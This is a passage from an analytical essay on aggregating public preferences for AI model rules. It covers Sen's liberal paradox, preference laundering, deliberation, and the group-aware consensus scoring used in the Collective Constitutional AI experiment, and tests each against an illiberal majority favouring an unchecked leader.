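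Sen's theorem generalises this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, no rule for ranking options can simultaneously accept every possible set of individual rankings, avoid cycles, follow unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each.

To prove it, suppose first that the two people's pairs have one option in common. Rankings like those of the loyalist and the dissident then produce a cycle, provided that everyone else shares the preference on which the two agree. Now suppose the pairs have nothing in common, so that the first person decides between x and y and the second between z and w. Let the first person rank the options w, x, y, z from best to worst, and the second y, z, w, x. Let everyone else prefer w to x and y to z. The first person's right puts x above y, and the second's puts z above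 w. Unanimity puts w above x and y above z. So x beats y, y beats z, z beats w, and w beats x. (If both people have the final say over the same pair, they only have to disagree.)

A right can override a unanimous preference, not just a majority's. If each person decides what to read, the dissident reads the paper and the loyalist doesn't, although both would prefer that only the loyalist read it. Accepting that result means overruling everyone. Overruling 60 per cent to keep a fixed limit is a smaller step, because the other 40 per cent want the protection.

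Unanimity can also be untrustworthy because it rests on overconfidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Support for an unchecked leader could work in the same way. Suppose two rival camps each value an unchecked leader from their own side at +10 and one from the other side at −20, with the present system at zero. If each camp thinks its own candidate has an 80 per cent chance of taking power, each expects 8 − 4 = 4, and the whole country favours the change. But the change is worthwhile for a camp only if its candidate's chance is better than two in three, which cannot be true for both camps.

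Sen's theorem does not show which rights a floor should contain, but it supports a floor of personal freedoms more directly than one that requires liberal democracy. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) points out that a personal veto makes sense for wallpaper but not for state surveillance, where it would let at least two individuals each dictate part of the policy. Similarly, a personal veto makes sense for reading the opposition's newspaper but not for whether the country has a parliament, because everyone in the country lives under the same system of government.

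Sen's critics say that he misdescribes rights, because a right to read a newspaper lets a person act in a certain way and does not rank whole outcomes for society. A floor on AI behaviour fits this view, since it can forbid a model from helping anyone stop the dissident from reading without ranking who should read what. This removes the cycle, but if each person does as he likes, the dissident still reads the paper, and both would still prefer that the loyalist read it.

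### Gibbard's answer: waiving a right

The loyalist could agree to read the paper if the dissident promised not to, and both would prefer that to what happens when each insists on his own rights. In 1974 Gibbard proposed that people should waive their rights in such cases. Under his rule, as set out in Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (1976), a person waives a right to one option over another if insisting on it would let others bring about a third option that he likes no better than the one he was trying to avoid. The others might do this by using their own rights or by following unanimous preferences.

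The loyalist has a right to leave the paper unread rather than read it himself. If he uses that right, the dissident can use his own right to read the paper rather than leave it unread, which the loyalist likes even less than reading it himself. So the loyalist waives his right. The dissident keeps his, because he uses it to avoid his last choice, that nobody reads the paper, and no other outcome could be worse for him. Without the loyalist's right, there is no cycle, and the loyalist reads the paper.

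Karni proved that people can exploit this rule by lying. In Gibbard's own example, Edwin prefers to stay single and Angelina wants to marry him, but he would rather marry her than see her marry the judge. If she pretends that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, Edwin gives up his right to remain single. The dissident can use the same trick. Suppose he does not want to read the paper but would enjoy making the loyalist read it. If he threatens to read it unless the loyalist does, the loyalist gives in. The loyalist can bluff too, by claiming that he would rather let the dissident read the paper than read it himself, so the outcome depends on who is better at making threats.

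A deal also needs enforcement. Once the dissident has given up the paper, the loyalist would rather throw it away than read it, so someone has to make sure he reads it. Even free cooperation does not always solve the problem. Breyer and Gardner (1980), in *Liberal paradox, game equilibrium, and Gibbard optimum*, modelled rights as a game and found that when people can form agreements, every possible outcome may still leave some group able to do better for itself by changing it.

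Gibbard's answer matters for illiberal majorities because it lets only the person who holds a right waive it. A supporter of the president can stop reading opposition newspapers or stay at home on election day. If 60 per cent of a country did this, they would give up only their own rights, and they could not vote to waive the rights of the other 40 per cent. Fixed limits could therefore allow people to waive their own rights while preventing a majority from abolishing everyone's, although a model would need good evidence that nobody had waived a right under threat.

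### Whether Sen's theorem makes universal alignment impossible

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to RLHF. Raters take the place of citizens, and the things they rank are sequences of prompts and answers. Some preferences are private in Sen's sense, such as a student's wish not to encounter language that she considers racist. Mishra concluded that a model trained democratically on everyone's values will always violate some user's private preferences, that alignment with everyone is impossible, and that every RLHF model will be misaligned with every user in some respect. (He also used Arrow's theorem, a related result about voting rules, though *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) suggests that its assumptions may not apply to AI systems.)

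Mishra's own example does not produce the conflict. Two raters rank the statements that a political party is fascist (1), that it is not fascist (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). The first rater ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the second ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets the second rater decide between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3, which gives the order 2, 3, 1. The only preference the raters share is for 3 over 1, and this order respects it, so there is no cycle. There would be a cycle if the first rater had the final say between 1 and 2, but what a model tells everyone about a political party is hardly a private matter for one rater to decide.

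Even a better example would not support Mishra's whole conclusion. *Rights and Social Choice* (2008) describes Sen's result as a proof that rights and unanimous preferences can conflict, but Mishra's "always" requires them to conflict in every case. If the loyalist didn't care what the dissident read, both could get what they wanted.

Even when a conflict arises, the developer can respect both people's rights by going against the preference they share, as happens when the dissident gets the newspaper. The theorem therefore does not show that someone must lose a right. Mishra's conclusion that private preferences must suffer depends on assuming that the model always follows unanimous preferences, a condition Sen thought a liberal might have to give up. Mishra also says that a rule that follows unanimous preferences can still protect one person's rights, so the theorem cannot show that every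 user ends up with a misaligned model.

Ordinary RLHF can override private preferences even without the conflict that Sen's theorem describes. When training follows the Borda count, no rater has the final say over anything, so other raters can outvote the student in Mishra's example. A developer could fix this by letting her choose how the model speaks to her. Other users would lose nothing unless they care how it speaks to her.

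Sen's conditions support the more modest conclusion that a developer cannot promise both to protect personal rights and to satisfy every unanimous preference, whatever those preferences turn out to be. The developer should say which promise it will drop when the two conflict. Mishra similarly advises companies to disclose how they combine ratings. He also recommends separate models for groups with shared values, but that would not settle the dispute over the newspaper, because a model built for loyalists would still have to deal with a loyalist who wants to control what the dissident reads.

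## The case for screening preferences before they are counted

The two men quarrel over the opposition newspaper only because each cares what the other reads. Supporters of screening think a developer who asks the public for rules should set aside preferences like these, which concern other people's lives, and preferences that rest on mistakes before counting the rest.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin calls screening preferences before they are counted "laundering preferences", as Chang explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000). Goodin's filter keeps some preferences out of the count, whereas a floor counts every preference but blocks certain results. He argues that blocking results is not enough, because a government that weighs a wish to humiliate someone has already shown that person disrespect. A developer that held a vote on barring an ethnic minority from its chatbot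 would still have treated the minority's access as something for others to vote on, even if it then announced that such a rule could never take effect.

### Malicious preferences

John Harsanyi, an economist and utilitarian, thought society should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible and give everyone's equal weight. That seems to give a sadist's pleasure the same weight as his victim's pain. Harsanyi answered that preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice should not count. He argued that we have a duty to give other people what they want because we owe them goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. The sadist remains a member of society, and his wishes for food and safety still count as much as anyone's.

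Giving malice a lower weight would not be enough. Suppose expelling a family reduces its members' combined welfare by 1,000 points and pleases each hostile neighbour by 1 point. The neighbours' total pleasure exceeds the family's loss once there are more than 1,000 of them. If a developer counts their pleasure at a hundredth of its strength, the threshold rises to 100,000, which is not many people in a national poll. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended counting such pleasures, arguing that real hatred is never intense enough to outweigh the suffering it causes. Chang replies that hatred doesn't have to be intense if enough people share it.

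However, Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences would leave most support for an unchecked leader in place. A shopkeeper who wants the president to ignore the courts may simply be tired of paying an extortion gang. A developer would need a broader test than malice to screen out his preference.

### Counting some people twice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed screening preferences by whom they concern. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about other people's. In his example, a white applicant might favour a law school's policy of excluding Black applicants because it improves his own chances of a place, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for Black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that a government that claims to treat people as equals should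 count only personal preferences.

Suppose a country of ten people is considering a censorship law. Four own newspapers that the law favours, and each would gain 1 unit. The other six would each lose 1 unit because they could no longer read or publish what they like. The gains and losses add up to 4 − 6 = −2, so the law should fail. Now suppose that the four also enjoy seeing the others silenced, and each gains another unit from that. The total becomes 8 − 6 = +2, so the law should pass, even though its effects on everyone's income and reading are the same and only the four's pleasure in silencing the others has been added.

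An ordinary ballot doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so the four would still lose by six votes to four. External preferences also affect ballots by bringing in voters who have nothing personal at stake. Suppose that two of the ten would gain from the law, four would lose and four would be unaffected. If people voted only on their own interests, the law would fail by four votes to two. But if the unaffected four vote for it because they dislike the writers it would silence, it passes by six to four.

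Dworkin called this double counting. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that ignoring people's external preferences undercounts those people and so fails to show them equal respect. Chang agrees that the phrase begs the question. Counting the four newspaper owners' second satisfaction looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that it shouldn't count. If a new law gave someone both a park and a school, nobody would say that counting both benefits counted that person twice.

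Dworkin later said that he had meant the phrase as a summary of his argument, which is about consistency. Suppose many people in a community love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice as much as anyone else's. If the government satisfies that wish like any other, Sarah gets more than her share, much as if the constitution had given her double weight. Satisfying a Nazi's wish that Jews should have fewer of their preferences satisfied would likewise give Jews less than their share. A government that weighs everyone's preferences equally because it thinks people are equals has already rejected the Nazi's theory, so it can't treat that theory as one more demand to be met.

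This applies to AI developers. If a company polls the public because everyone deserves an equal say, that principle gives it a reason to ignore a request from 60 per cent of a country to give the other 40 per cent less weight.

Chang doubts that counting the Nazi's preference is really contradictory, since a person can think a theory false and still count the disappointment of those who believe it. But anyone who does so becomes partly a political pollster, acting on views because they are popular, despite thinking them wrong. Some majoritarians would happily accept that description, but it is harder to accept for those who favour majority rule because it treats people as equals, which is the most common reason for favouring it.

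### Where the line would fall

External preferences, meaning preferences about other people, include favouritism as well as hatred. Dworkin excluded both, so he would not count a white man's greater pleasure in the success of other whites, even if the man wished Black people well. Harsanyi at first counted people's concern for family and friends, but according to Chang he later agreed that all external preferences should be excluded.

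Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, would exclude even purely benevolent preferences, because counting both a child's welfare and her aunt's concern for it counts the child's welfare more than once. Ng does count the happiness the aunt feels when the child does well. By the same test, the pleasure the four newspaper owners take in silencing the others would seem to count too, as long as they really feel it. So two screens that both aim to prevent multiple counting could disagree about the censorship law.

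Dworkin's version also excludes personal preferences that grow out of moral views, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang points out that a planner who ignored such wishes would, oddly, have a reason to make environmentalists recycle less, because recycling takes time and their satisfaction from it wouldn't count. Chang would therefore count people's moral preferences about their own lives but not about how others should live.

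The distinction between personal and external preferences makes a workable rule for chatbots. A user who doesn't want her own assistant to criticise the president has a personal preference, whatever her reasons, but if she wants nobody's assistant to criticise him, her preference is external. Companies that let users adjust their own assistants already satisfy many personal preferences without asking what anyone else thinks.

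The rule is much harder to apply to a vote on how all assistants should behave. A ballot records a yes or a no without the reason, and voters may not be able to give their reasons accurately. Dworkin discussed this problem in the case of pornography, where objections mix personal distaste with moral disapproval so thoroughly that even the objectors could not separate them. He concluded that since a democracy can't screen votes one by one, it should protect the rights that external preferences are most likely to threaten, such as free expression. For votes, then, Dworkin's argument supports a floor, and it adds to the case for one by explaining why a majority has no complaint when the floor overrides its vote.

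Ratings raise a different problem, because they may not express a view about society at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of preference that alignment researchers tend to conflate. Welfare preferences concern a person's own welfare. All-things-considered preferences concern what would be best overall, including for other people. Elicited preferences are whatever an alignment technique collects. If a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes. Their answers are evidence about their own welfare, but don't show that they think such a model would be right, all things considered.

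Raters in RLHF usually judge whether a response is good of its kind, for example whether it is helpful or harmless, so a rater who prefers an essay in favour of strong leaders may only have thought it better written. Applying Dworkin's screen to these ratings would remove much of the data that makes models safe, because people who mark an answer as harmful are often worried about what it would do to others.

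Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest other ways to address kinds of discrimination that most raters may not notice. A developer could recruit raters from the groups most at risk, or even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. Both methods would give an opposition journalist a large say in how a model treats requests from the president's aide, and nobody would have to examine other people's motives. But someone must still decide which groups are most at risk.

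### Why the screen removes liberal preferences too

A form of government applies to everyone who lives under it, so almost any preference about it is external. The 60 per cent who want a leader free of parliament and the 40 per cent who want parliament to stay are both choosing for the whole country. Someone who hopes that strangers will be free to speak, worship and vote is also expressing a preference about what other people should be allowed to do. A neutral screen therefore cannot remove the majority's view and keep the minority's.

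Chang makes a similar point about political theory. Dworkin's argument from consistency requires a utilitarian to ignore every preference that comes from a rival theory, including John Rawls's theory, which is egalitarian and far from Nazism.

Removing both sides' external preferences is not neutral and can make an illiberal policy more likely. Suppose a country of 100 people is considering whether to let the president jail protesters without trial. Ten people protest regularly and would each lose 5, or 50 in total. The other 90 would each gain 0.6 from quieter streets, or 54 in total, so the policy passes with a net gain of 4. If external preferences also count, 40 of the 90 lose 1 each because they hate to see protesters jailed, and another 20 gain 1 each because they enjoy it. The total is then 54 − 50 − 40 + 20 = −16, and the policy fails. The screen protects a minority from other people's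 contempt in Dworkin's kind of case, but here it removes the protection that protesters get from other people's concern.

One could screen out only those preferences that deny that people are equal. Some legal scholars whom Chang cites have suggested something like this, and it would exclude a proposal to take the vote away from an ethnic minority. It would not exclude the preference of the shopkeeper, who wants an unchecked leader for everybody and doesn't think his neighbours matter less than he does. He might say that all citizens would be equally subject to the president. His liberal neighbour would answer that the president would then be more than an equal. They disagree about what political equality requires, and a screen that settled the question would no longer be neutral between them.

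A better reply for a defender of the screen is that a preference about one's own vote is personal. The screen therefore keeps the wish of each of the 40 per cent to have a say in who governs them, but removes anyone's wish to take away someone else's vote. It treats the two sides alike in principle, but favours a system in which everyone who wants a vote has one.

This reply partly rescues the screen, but it depends on how a developer combines the remaining preferences. If the developer simply adds them up, many people's interest in quieter streets can still outweigh a few people's interest in voting, as in the case of the protesters. To prevent that, the developer would have to treat the claim to a vote as a right, which would reintroduce a floor. The reply also helps less with courts and parliaments than with votes, because people share those institutions and can't each have their own.

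### Keeping the interest and dropping the regime

People often want a form of government as a means to something else. The shopkeeper wants to keep his takings, and he supports an unchecked president because he thinks one would break the gangs, as many Salvadorans believe theirs has. A developer could count the shopkeeper's interest in safety, which is plainly personal, and ignore his choice of regime as a means to it. The model would then help with policing plans and advice for victims of extortion, but would not treat the shopkeeper's answer to a pollster as a reason to help the president get around parliament.

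*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) supports looking behind people's answers in this way because a bare preference has no record of where it came from. Someone who puts career before family looks the same whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Plain-text rules have a related weakness, because political slogans can end up in them. The paper argues that AI systems should use richer descriptions that distinguish what people care about from passing fashions and outside pressure. Such a system might ask the shopkeeper what he hopes a strong leader would do for him, and record "safe streets" rather than "strong leader". The paper concedes that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

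Screening works best when people are mistaken about how to get what they want. Suppose a shopkeeper supports an unchecked president because he wants to be safe from gangs. If unchecked leaders don't reduce crime, he loses nothing he cares about when a developer sets aside his choice of regime. But he may be right that this president, in this country, would get rid of the gangs faster than the courts would allow. His interest in safety then supports his choice of regime, and the developer needs another reason to set it aside.

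Other supporters see strong rule as right in itself, rather than as a means to something else. They may believe that a nation ought to have a single will, or that God has chosen its ruler. These supporters have no separate interest that explains their view, so a developer who insists on finding one will probably invent it.

The method also has to treat liberals the same way. Many people value democracy because they expect it to bring peace and prosperity. If a developer keeps those interests but discards people's preferences about the regime, it no longer has anyone's opinion about how to govern, only what they want from government. It would then have to judge for itself which system would best deliver it. That is rule by experts, and it gives the developer more power than following either side would.

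### Correcting preferences through reflection

A developer could ask what people would want if they thought the matter through, instead of sorting preferences by subject. Harsanyi combined this idea with his exclusion of malicious preferences. He noted that the preferences people show in their behaviour may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. He defined their "true" preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind.

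Some support for unchecked rule would fail this test. The two rival camps each expected their own leader to take power, so at least one would change its mind if fully informed. But the test could also let through a preference for strong rule and screen out a liberal one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution. An AI system can aim for them when people's preferences change only because they learn something. But preferences also drift, change when people adopt a new way of life, and adapt to living conditions, including oppressive ones. Someone who has spent thirty years under one ruler may no longer want elections. The new preference isn't better informed than the old one, so the standard of full information doesn't determine which to follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes of value.

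The most ambitious scheme of this type is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligent system. The system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky hoped this would keep programmers from imposing their own values and give rival groups less reason to fight over who builds the system.

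In the divided country, the 60 and the 40 per cent might converge on parliamentary government or on the strong leader once they knew more, or they might stay divided, in which case the system would not settle the question. Nobody can say in advance which would happen, and the system's answer would be hard to check afterwards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is far from clear how to put such an abstract principle into practice. Whoever builds the system also has to define "knowing more" and "growing up further together". Edelman and colleagues make the same objection to laundered preferences generally. They argue that a preference ordering doesn't show what counts as full information, so someone has to make a moral judgement about it.

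### What deliberation changes

Real people can also do some of the reflecting. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together to talk in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with one another. The researchers then repeat the survey, ideally also with a control group that did not take part. A citizens' assembly usually meets for longer and ends with recommendations.

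This is in one respect the opposite of Dworkin's exercise. Goodin observed that people tend to launder their own preferences in public. At village meetings in Thailand, for example, people voted on public works differently than they had said they would, because the community's needs came to matter more to them during the discussion. Views about the community are largely external preferences, so deliberation tends to strengthen the preferences that Dworkin's screen would remove. A developer who used both would have to decide which to trust.

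*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reviews the evidence that deliberation improves opinions. Participants learn facts about policy, moderate their positions and become less hostile to political opponents, and this drop in hostility can last. They are also more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. This is encouraging for anyone who worries about illiberal majorities, but people could become more moderate and less hostile and still support an unchecked leader.

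*America in One Room*, a 2019 experiment, shows the difference. It brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group answered the same questions without attending. Republican participants' support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from about 80 per cent to about 40, a large change in an external preference. The share of all participants who thought American democracy was working well rose from about 30 per cent to about 60.

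The second result measures satisfaction with democracy rather than commitment to it, so it is less relevant to illiberal government than it sounds. A supporter of an unchecked president may be very satisfied with how democracy is working while that president is winning. It is also unclear what the participants had learned, since a weekend of polite conversation with strangers gives people good reason to think better of their fellow citizens but little reason to think that Congress works well. And because the discussions were about policy, not forms of government, the experiment cannot show whether deliberation would have changed the minds of people who support unchecked rule.

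In 2023, Braley, Pentland and colleagues published experiments that measured support for democratic norms directly, though without any deliberation. They first surveyed 1,973 American partisans and found that people were more willing to break democratic norms if they believed the other party would. In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, they then told partisans how committed their opponents were to those norms. People who learned that they had been too suspicious became more committed to democratic norms and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

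This is the clearest available example of correcting an illiberal preference. The participants held a false factual belief, and their preference weakened once they learned the truth. Correcting beliefs does not help where the other side really does intend to subvert democracy, and accurate information might then make people more willing to break democratic norms first.

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are also limited by their size. The polls rarely involve more than a few hundred people, and the assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members. If 60 per cent of a country favours an unchecked leader, the share in a randomly selected assembly of 50 will fall between about 46 and 74 per cent 19 times out of 20. With 500 people, the range narrows to between about 56 and 64 per cent. People who distrust public institutions may also be less likely to accept an invitation from one.

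Enríquez and colleagues want AI systems to make deliberation practical for very large numbers of people by translating, moderating and summarising what they write. They acknowledge that language models lean towards Western values, can reinforce extreme views by flattering users, and tend to underrepresent minority opinions in summaries. If a model with liberal leanings moderated a national debate about the president's powers, and support for the president fell, his supporters would have good reason to suspect the model of bias.

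### Who decides whether a preference has been corrected

How people came to hold a new opinion is a better test of it than whether they approve of it afterwards. Walzer's Algerians would have been content with their new opinions once the Swedish chemical had changed their minds, even though they had learned nothing. The partisans in Braley's experiments changed their minds because they learned something true that they would have thought relevant beforehand. Yudkowsky had a similar concern, and used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. If nobody could make the shopkeeper understand why he would come to oppose the president, it is hard to call the new opinion his own.

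Organisers of a deliberation can try to earn the trust of both sides by letting each side choose half of the experts and approve the briefing papers, and by publishing the discussions. But the format is not entirely neutral, because it gives every participant an equal chance to speak and requires them all to justify their views to each other. It therefore has the same bootstrapping problem as voting. Someone who thinks that a leader should not have to explain himself has to set that belief aside to take part.

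Before the deliberation begins, a developer can also ask itself whether it would accept the result if support for an unchecked leader rose from 60 to 70 per cent after a well-run weekend of discussion. If it would, it is using reflection to find out what people want. If it would call the result a failure and start again, it has a fixed limit in mind, and would do better to announce that limit as a floor and defend it openly.

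Goodin thought public officials could sometimes judge people's interests better than the people themselves, in matters such as smoking, because officials look at statistics while each smoker thinks he will be the exception. He trusted officials to do this because voters can remove those who do it badly. Users cannot vote out a company that corrects their preferences, and supporters of an unchecked leader may be willing to give up their power to remove officials.

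## The case for requiring agreement across groups

A developer who does not want to correct anyone's preferences can instead consider how widely support for a proposal is spread. Under majority rule, the same 60 per cent of a country can win every vote. Those who favour cross-group agreement would give an AI system a rule only if every large body of opinion mostly accepted it. The 60 per cent could still propose any rule, but it would be adopted only if the other 40 per cent mostly accepted it too.

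The main attraction of requiring agreement across groups is that the developer does not have to pass judgement on anyone. If a proposal for an unchecked leader fails, it fails because a large group of fellow citizens rejected it, not because a company's staff thought it wrong. Nobody has to guess at voters' motives either, as a screen would require. Huang and colleagues add that people are less likely to reject the resulting rules if their own side mostly agreed to them.

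### The Collective Constitutional AI experiment

Huang and colleagues tried this in 2023 with Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project's Collective Constitutional AI experiment. Their sample of 1,002 American adults may not have been racially representative, because the survey company did not track race. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. In pilots without this requirement, people had submitted a lot of off-topic text.

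Participants voted on Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass" for each statement. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The organisers supplied the first 21, including "The AI should act in support of democracy".

The participants contributed 1,127 statements, and the Collective Intelligence Project cut these to 275. It removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly worded to understand. It also removed demands that a constitution could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity. Huang and colleagues say the removed statements included a proposal to keep people with criminal records away from AI, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with their choices. If a participant proposed that AI systems support a strong leader, a moderator could plausibly remove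 the statement as irrelevant, and then nobody would vote on it.

Polis used the 38,252 votes to place everyone on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and a clustering algorithm divided the map into two opinion groups. For each statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplied the results:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

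The formula multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, so a statement that 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other support scores 0.72. Each additional group adds another term. Because only agreement counts, a "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree". The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, says the platform adds a few imaginary votes to each group's count so that a few real votes cannot produce an extreme estimate. It designed the score so that a small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if everyone else supports it.

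Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The researchers kept only as many ideas as Anthropic's own constitution contained, which produced an effective cut-off of 0.723. The cut-off did not reflect any view about how much agreement is enough. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, the researchers had 75 principles.

### What the trained model did

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, especially disability, which several participants had raised. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models' harmlessness ratings differed by 22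 points on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into scores, but the paper labels these scores inconsistently, so it is unclear which model the raters thought less harmful.

On political survey questions, the model whose rules the public set matched Americans' opinions slightly less than the other model did. The difference was two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model declined more often to give an opinion.

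Some differences in the models' answers closely match the constitutions. The public's constitution includes an instruction to choose the "least scary" response, and the model trained on it declined to tell a scary story about death, while the other model told one. But the researchers had no direct test of how well either model followed its principles, so this match is weaker evidence than it looks. They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict.

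This matters for the aide who wants a plan for governing without parliament. Under the constitution, the model should obey the law, avoid extreme beliefs, respect human rights to freedom and equality, and be as helpful as possible. A model that followed it would probably refuse to forge evidence against a judge. If the aide wanted a lawful amendment that ended judicial review, the principles would conflict.

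Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints both documents in full. The company's own 58 principles mention free expression, assembly and participation in government, but the public's 75 mention none of these, nor democracy. The organisers' statement about supporting democracy is not among the 75, and Huang and colleagues don't report its score or explain its absence. Its absence doesn't show that the participants disliked democracy. They may have wanted a chatbot to stay out of politics, or many of them may have passed on the statement.

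### Testing the rule on an unchecked leader

Suppose someone proposes that an AI system favour a leader free of parliament and the courts, and someone else proposes that it protect opposition parties. If the opinion groups are equal in size and the cut-off is 0.723, the rule gives these results:

| Proposal | Agreement in each group | Overall support | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour an unchecked leader | 95% and 29% | 62% | 0.28 | Fails |
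| Favour an unchecked leader | 85% and 85% | 85% | 0.7225 | Just fails |
| Favour an unchecked leader | 86% and 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Passes |
| Favour an unchecked leader | 86%, 86% and 86% | 86% | 0.64 | Fails |
| Protect opposition parties | 95% and 40% | 67.5% | 0.38 | Fails |

The rule stops a 62 per cent majority that comes mostly from one group, but not an 86 per cent majority spread evenly across both groups, because it measures how divisive a proposal is, not how illiberal it is. Where illiberal views are common on all sides, a developer who wants to keep them out also needs a floor.

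Protection for opposition parties fails under the rule requiring agreement across groups, even though more than two-thirds of people support that protection. The rule only protects groups from new principles they dislike and does not guarantee them the principles they need.

A statement can pass only if at least 72.3 per cent of every group agrees, because the product of the groups' shares cannot exceed the lowest share. Anything that passes therefore has a large majority behind it. Majoritarians will object to what the rule blocks, but they have no reason to fear that it will enact something most people oppose.

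The third and fourth rows of the table differ only in the number of groups. Each extra group multiplies the score by another number below one, so the same level of support produces a lower score. To pass, a statement needs about 85 per cent support in each group when there are two groups, about 90 per cent when there are three, and about 94 per cent when there are five. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that there is no single right way to detect opinion groups. An analyst could therefore change the result by choosing a different clustering method, even if no one changed their mind.

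Another way to score a statement is to use the level of agreement in the group that likes it least. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) measures consensus this way. A statement with 86 per cent support in every group scores 0.86 however many groups there are. The drawback is that higher support in the other groups doesn't raise the score, so a statement with 95 per cent support in one group and 70 in another scores the same as one with 70 in both.

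Neither score accounts for group size. Suppose one group has 900 members and the other 100, and both support a proposal at the same rate. One person switching sides changes the small group's rate by one percentage point, but the large group's by only a ninth of a point. Under group-aware consensus, a member of the small group therefore has nine times as much influence on the score. This violates May's condition that a rule treat all voters alike.

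Federal countries often give small states extra weight too, and few people think this makes them undemocratic. But Polis groups, unlike states, are defined by how people vote, so a few hundred organised participants could perhaps get their own group, and with it a veto, by voting identically.

### Minorities without a group

Polis finds the divisions that best explain the votes as a whole. These will usually be a country's main political divisions. A small persecuted minority may be split between the groups on either side, or fall entirely within one group, where others outnumber it.

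Suppose 1,000 participants form two groups of 500, and one group includes all 20 members of a religious sect. Someone proposes that AI systems help the police identify the sect's members. All 20 object, but 90 per cent of the other participants in each group agree. Agreement is 86.4 per cent in the group that includes the sect and 90 per cent in the other, so the proposal scores 0.78 and passes. If the 20 had formed a third group, the score would have been close to zero.

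A much larger minority can lose in the same way. If its members are spread evenly across two groups and everyone else supports a proposal, the minority must make up about 15 per cent of the population to stop it. Moderators might delete the proposal about the sect as hateful before anyone voted on it, but then a fixed limit, rather than the scoring rule, would be protecting the sect.

Sampling makes this worse. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI cast at most 139 votes per statement on average, so if 20 of the 1,002 had belonged to such a sect, only about three of them would have voted on any given statement. A developer could recruit more people from at-risk minorities, or define a group in advance for each of those minorities. Someone would then have to decide which minorities get a group, and a government that persecutes a sect will not want that sect to have one.

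### When both sides are blocked

The organisers' own statements in the experiment included one asking the AI to put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and another asking it to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Huang and colleagues report that both were left out of the constitution for lack of agreement across the groups. The constitution therefore does not settle which should take priority, and the model's answer to a user who asks depends on its other principles and earlier training.

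The same would happen in a country divided over its president. The 40 per cent could block a duty to help him overcome parliament, and the 60 per cent could block a duty to refuse. But when the aide asks for the plan, the model must still either help or refuse. If the developer trained it to help with any lawful request, it will help, and the president's supporters will get what they wanted without winning the vote. If the developer trained it to avoid partisan work, it will refuse, and his opponents will get what they wanted instead. So the developer still makes the choice that the vote was meant to take away from it.

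Defaults matter even more once a rule exists. Suppose an earlier public, or a government, had already put a duty to obey the president into the model's constitution, and repeal also needed a score of 0.723. Then 28 per cent of one group, or 14 per cent of the population if the two groups are equal in size, could keep the duty in place. Requiring broad agreement protects existing liberal and authoritarian arrangements equally. A developer could make every rule expire unless both groups renewed it, but some default would still apply afterwards.

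On questions of opinion, a developer can still look for agreement on the answer even if people cannot agree on a rule. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes that a neutral answer is one that people on each side approve of equally, and as highly as possible. The aim is to keep people on all sides using the same source of information. To decide which sides to represent, the paper uses a principle called justified representation. If an answer has room for four sides, any group that holds similar views and makes up at least a quarter of the population is entitled to have its view represented.

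This test depends on how many people hold a view, not on how good their arguments are, so support for an unchecked leader would qualify in many countries and the sect's views would not. Equal approval works for a balanced essay on strong leaders, but it is harder to say what a balanced response to the aide would be, because one side thinks nobody should write the plan the aide wants.

### Giving each group a share

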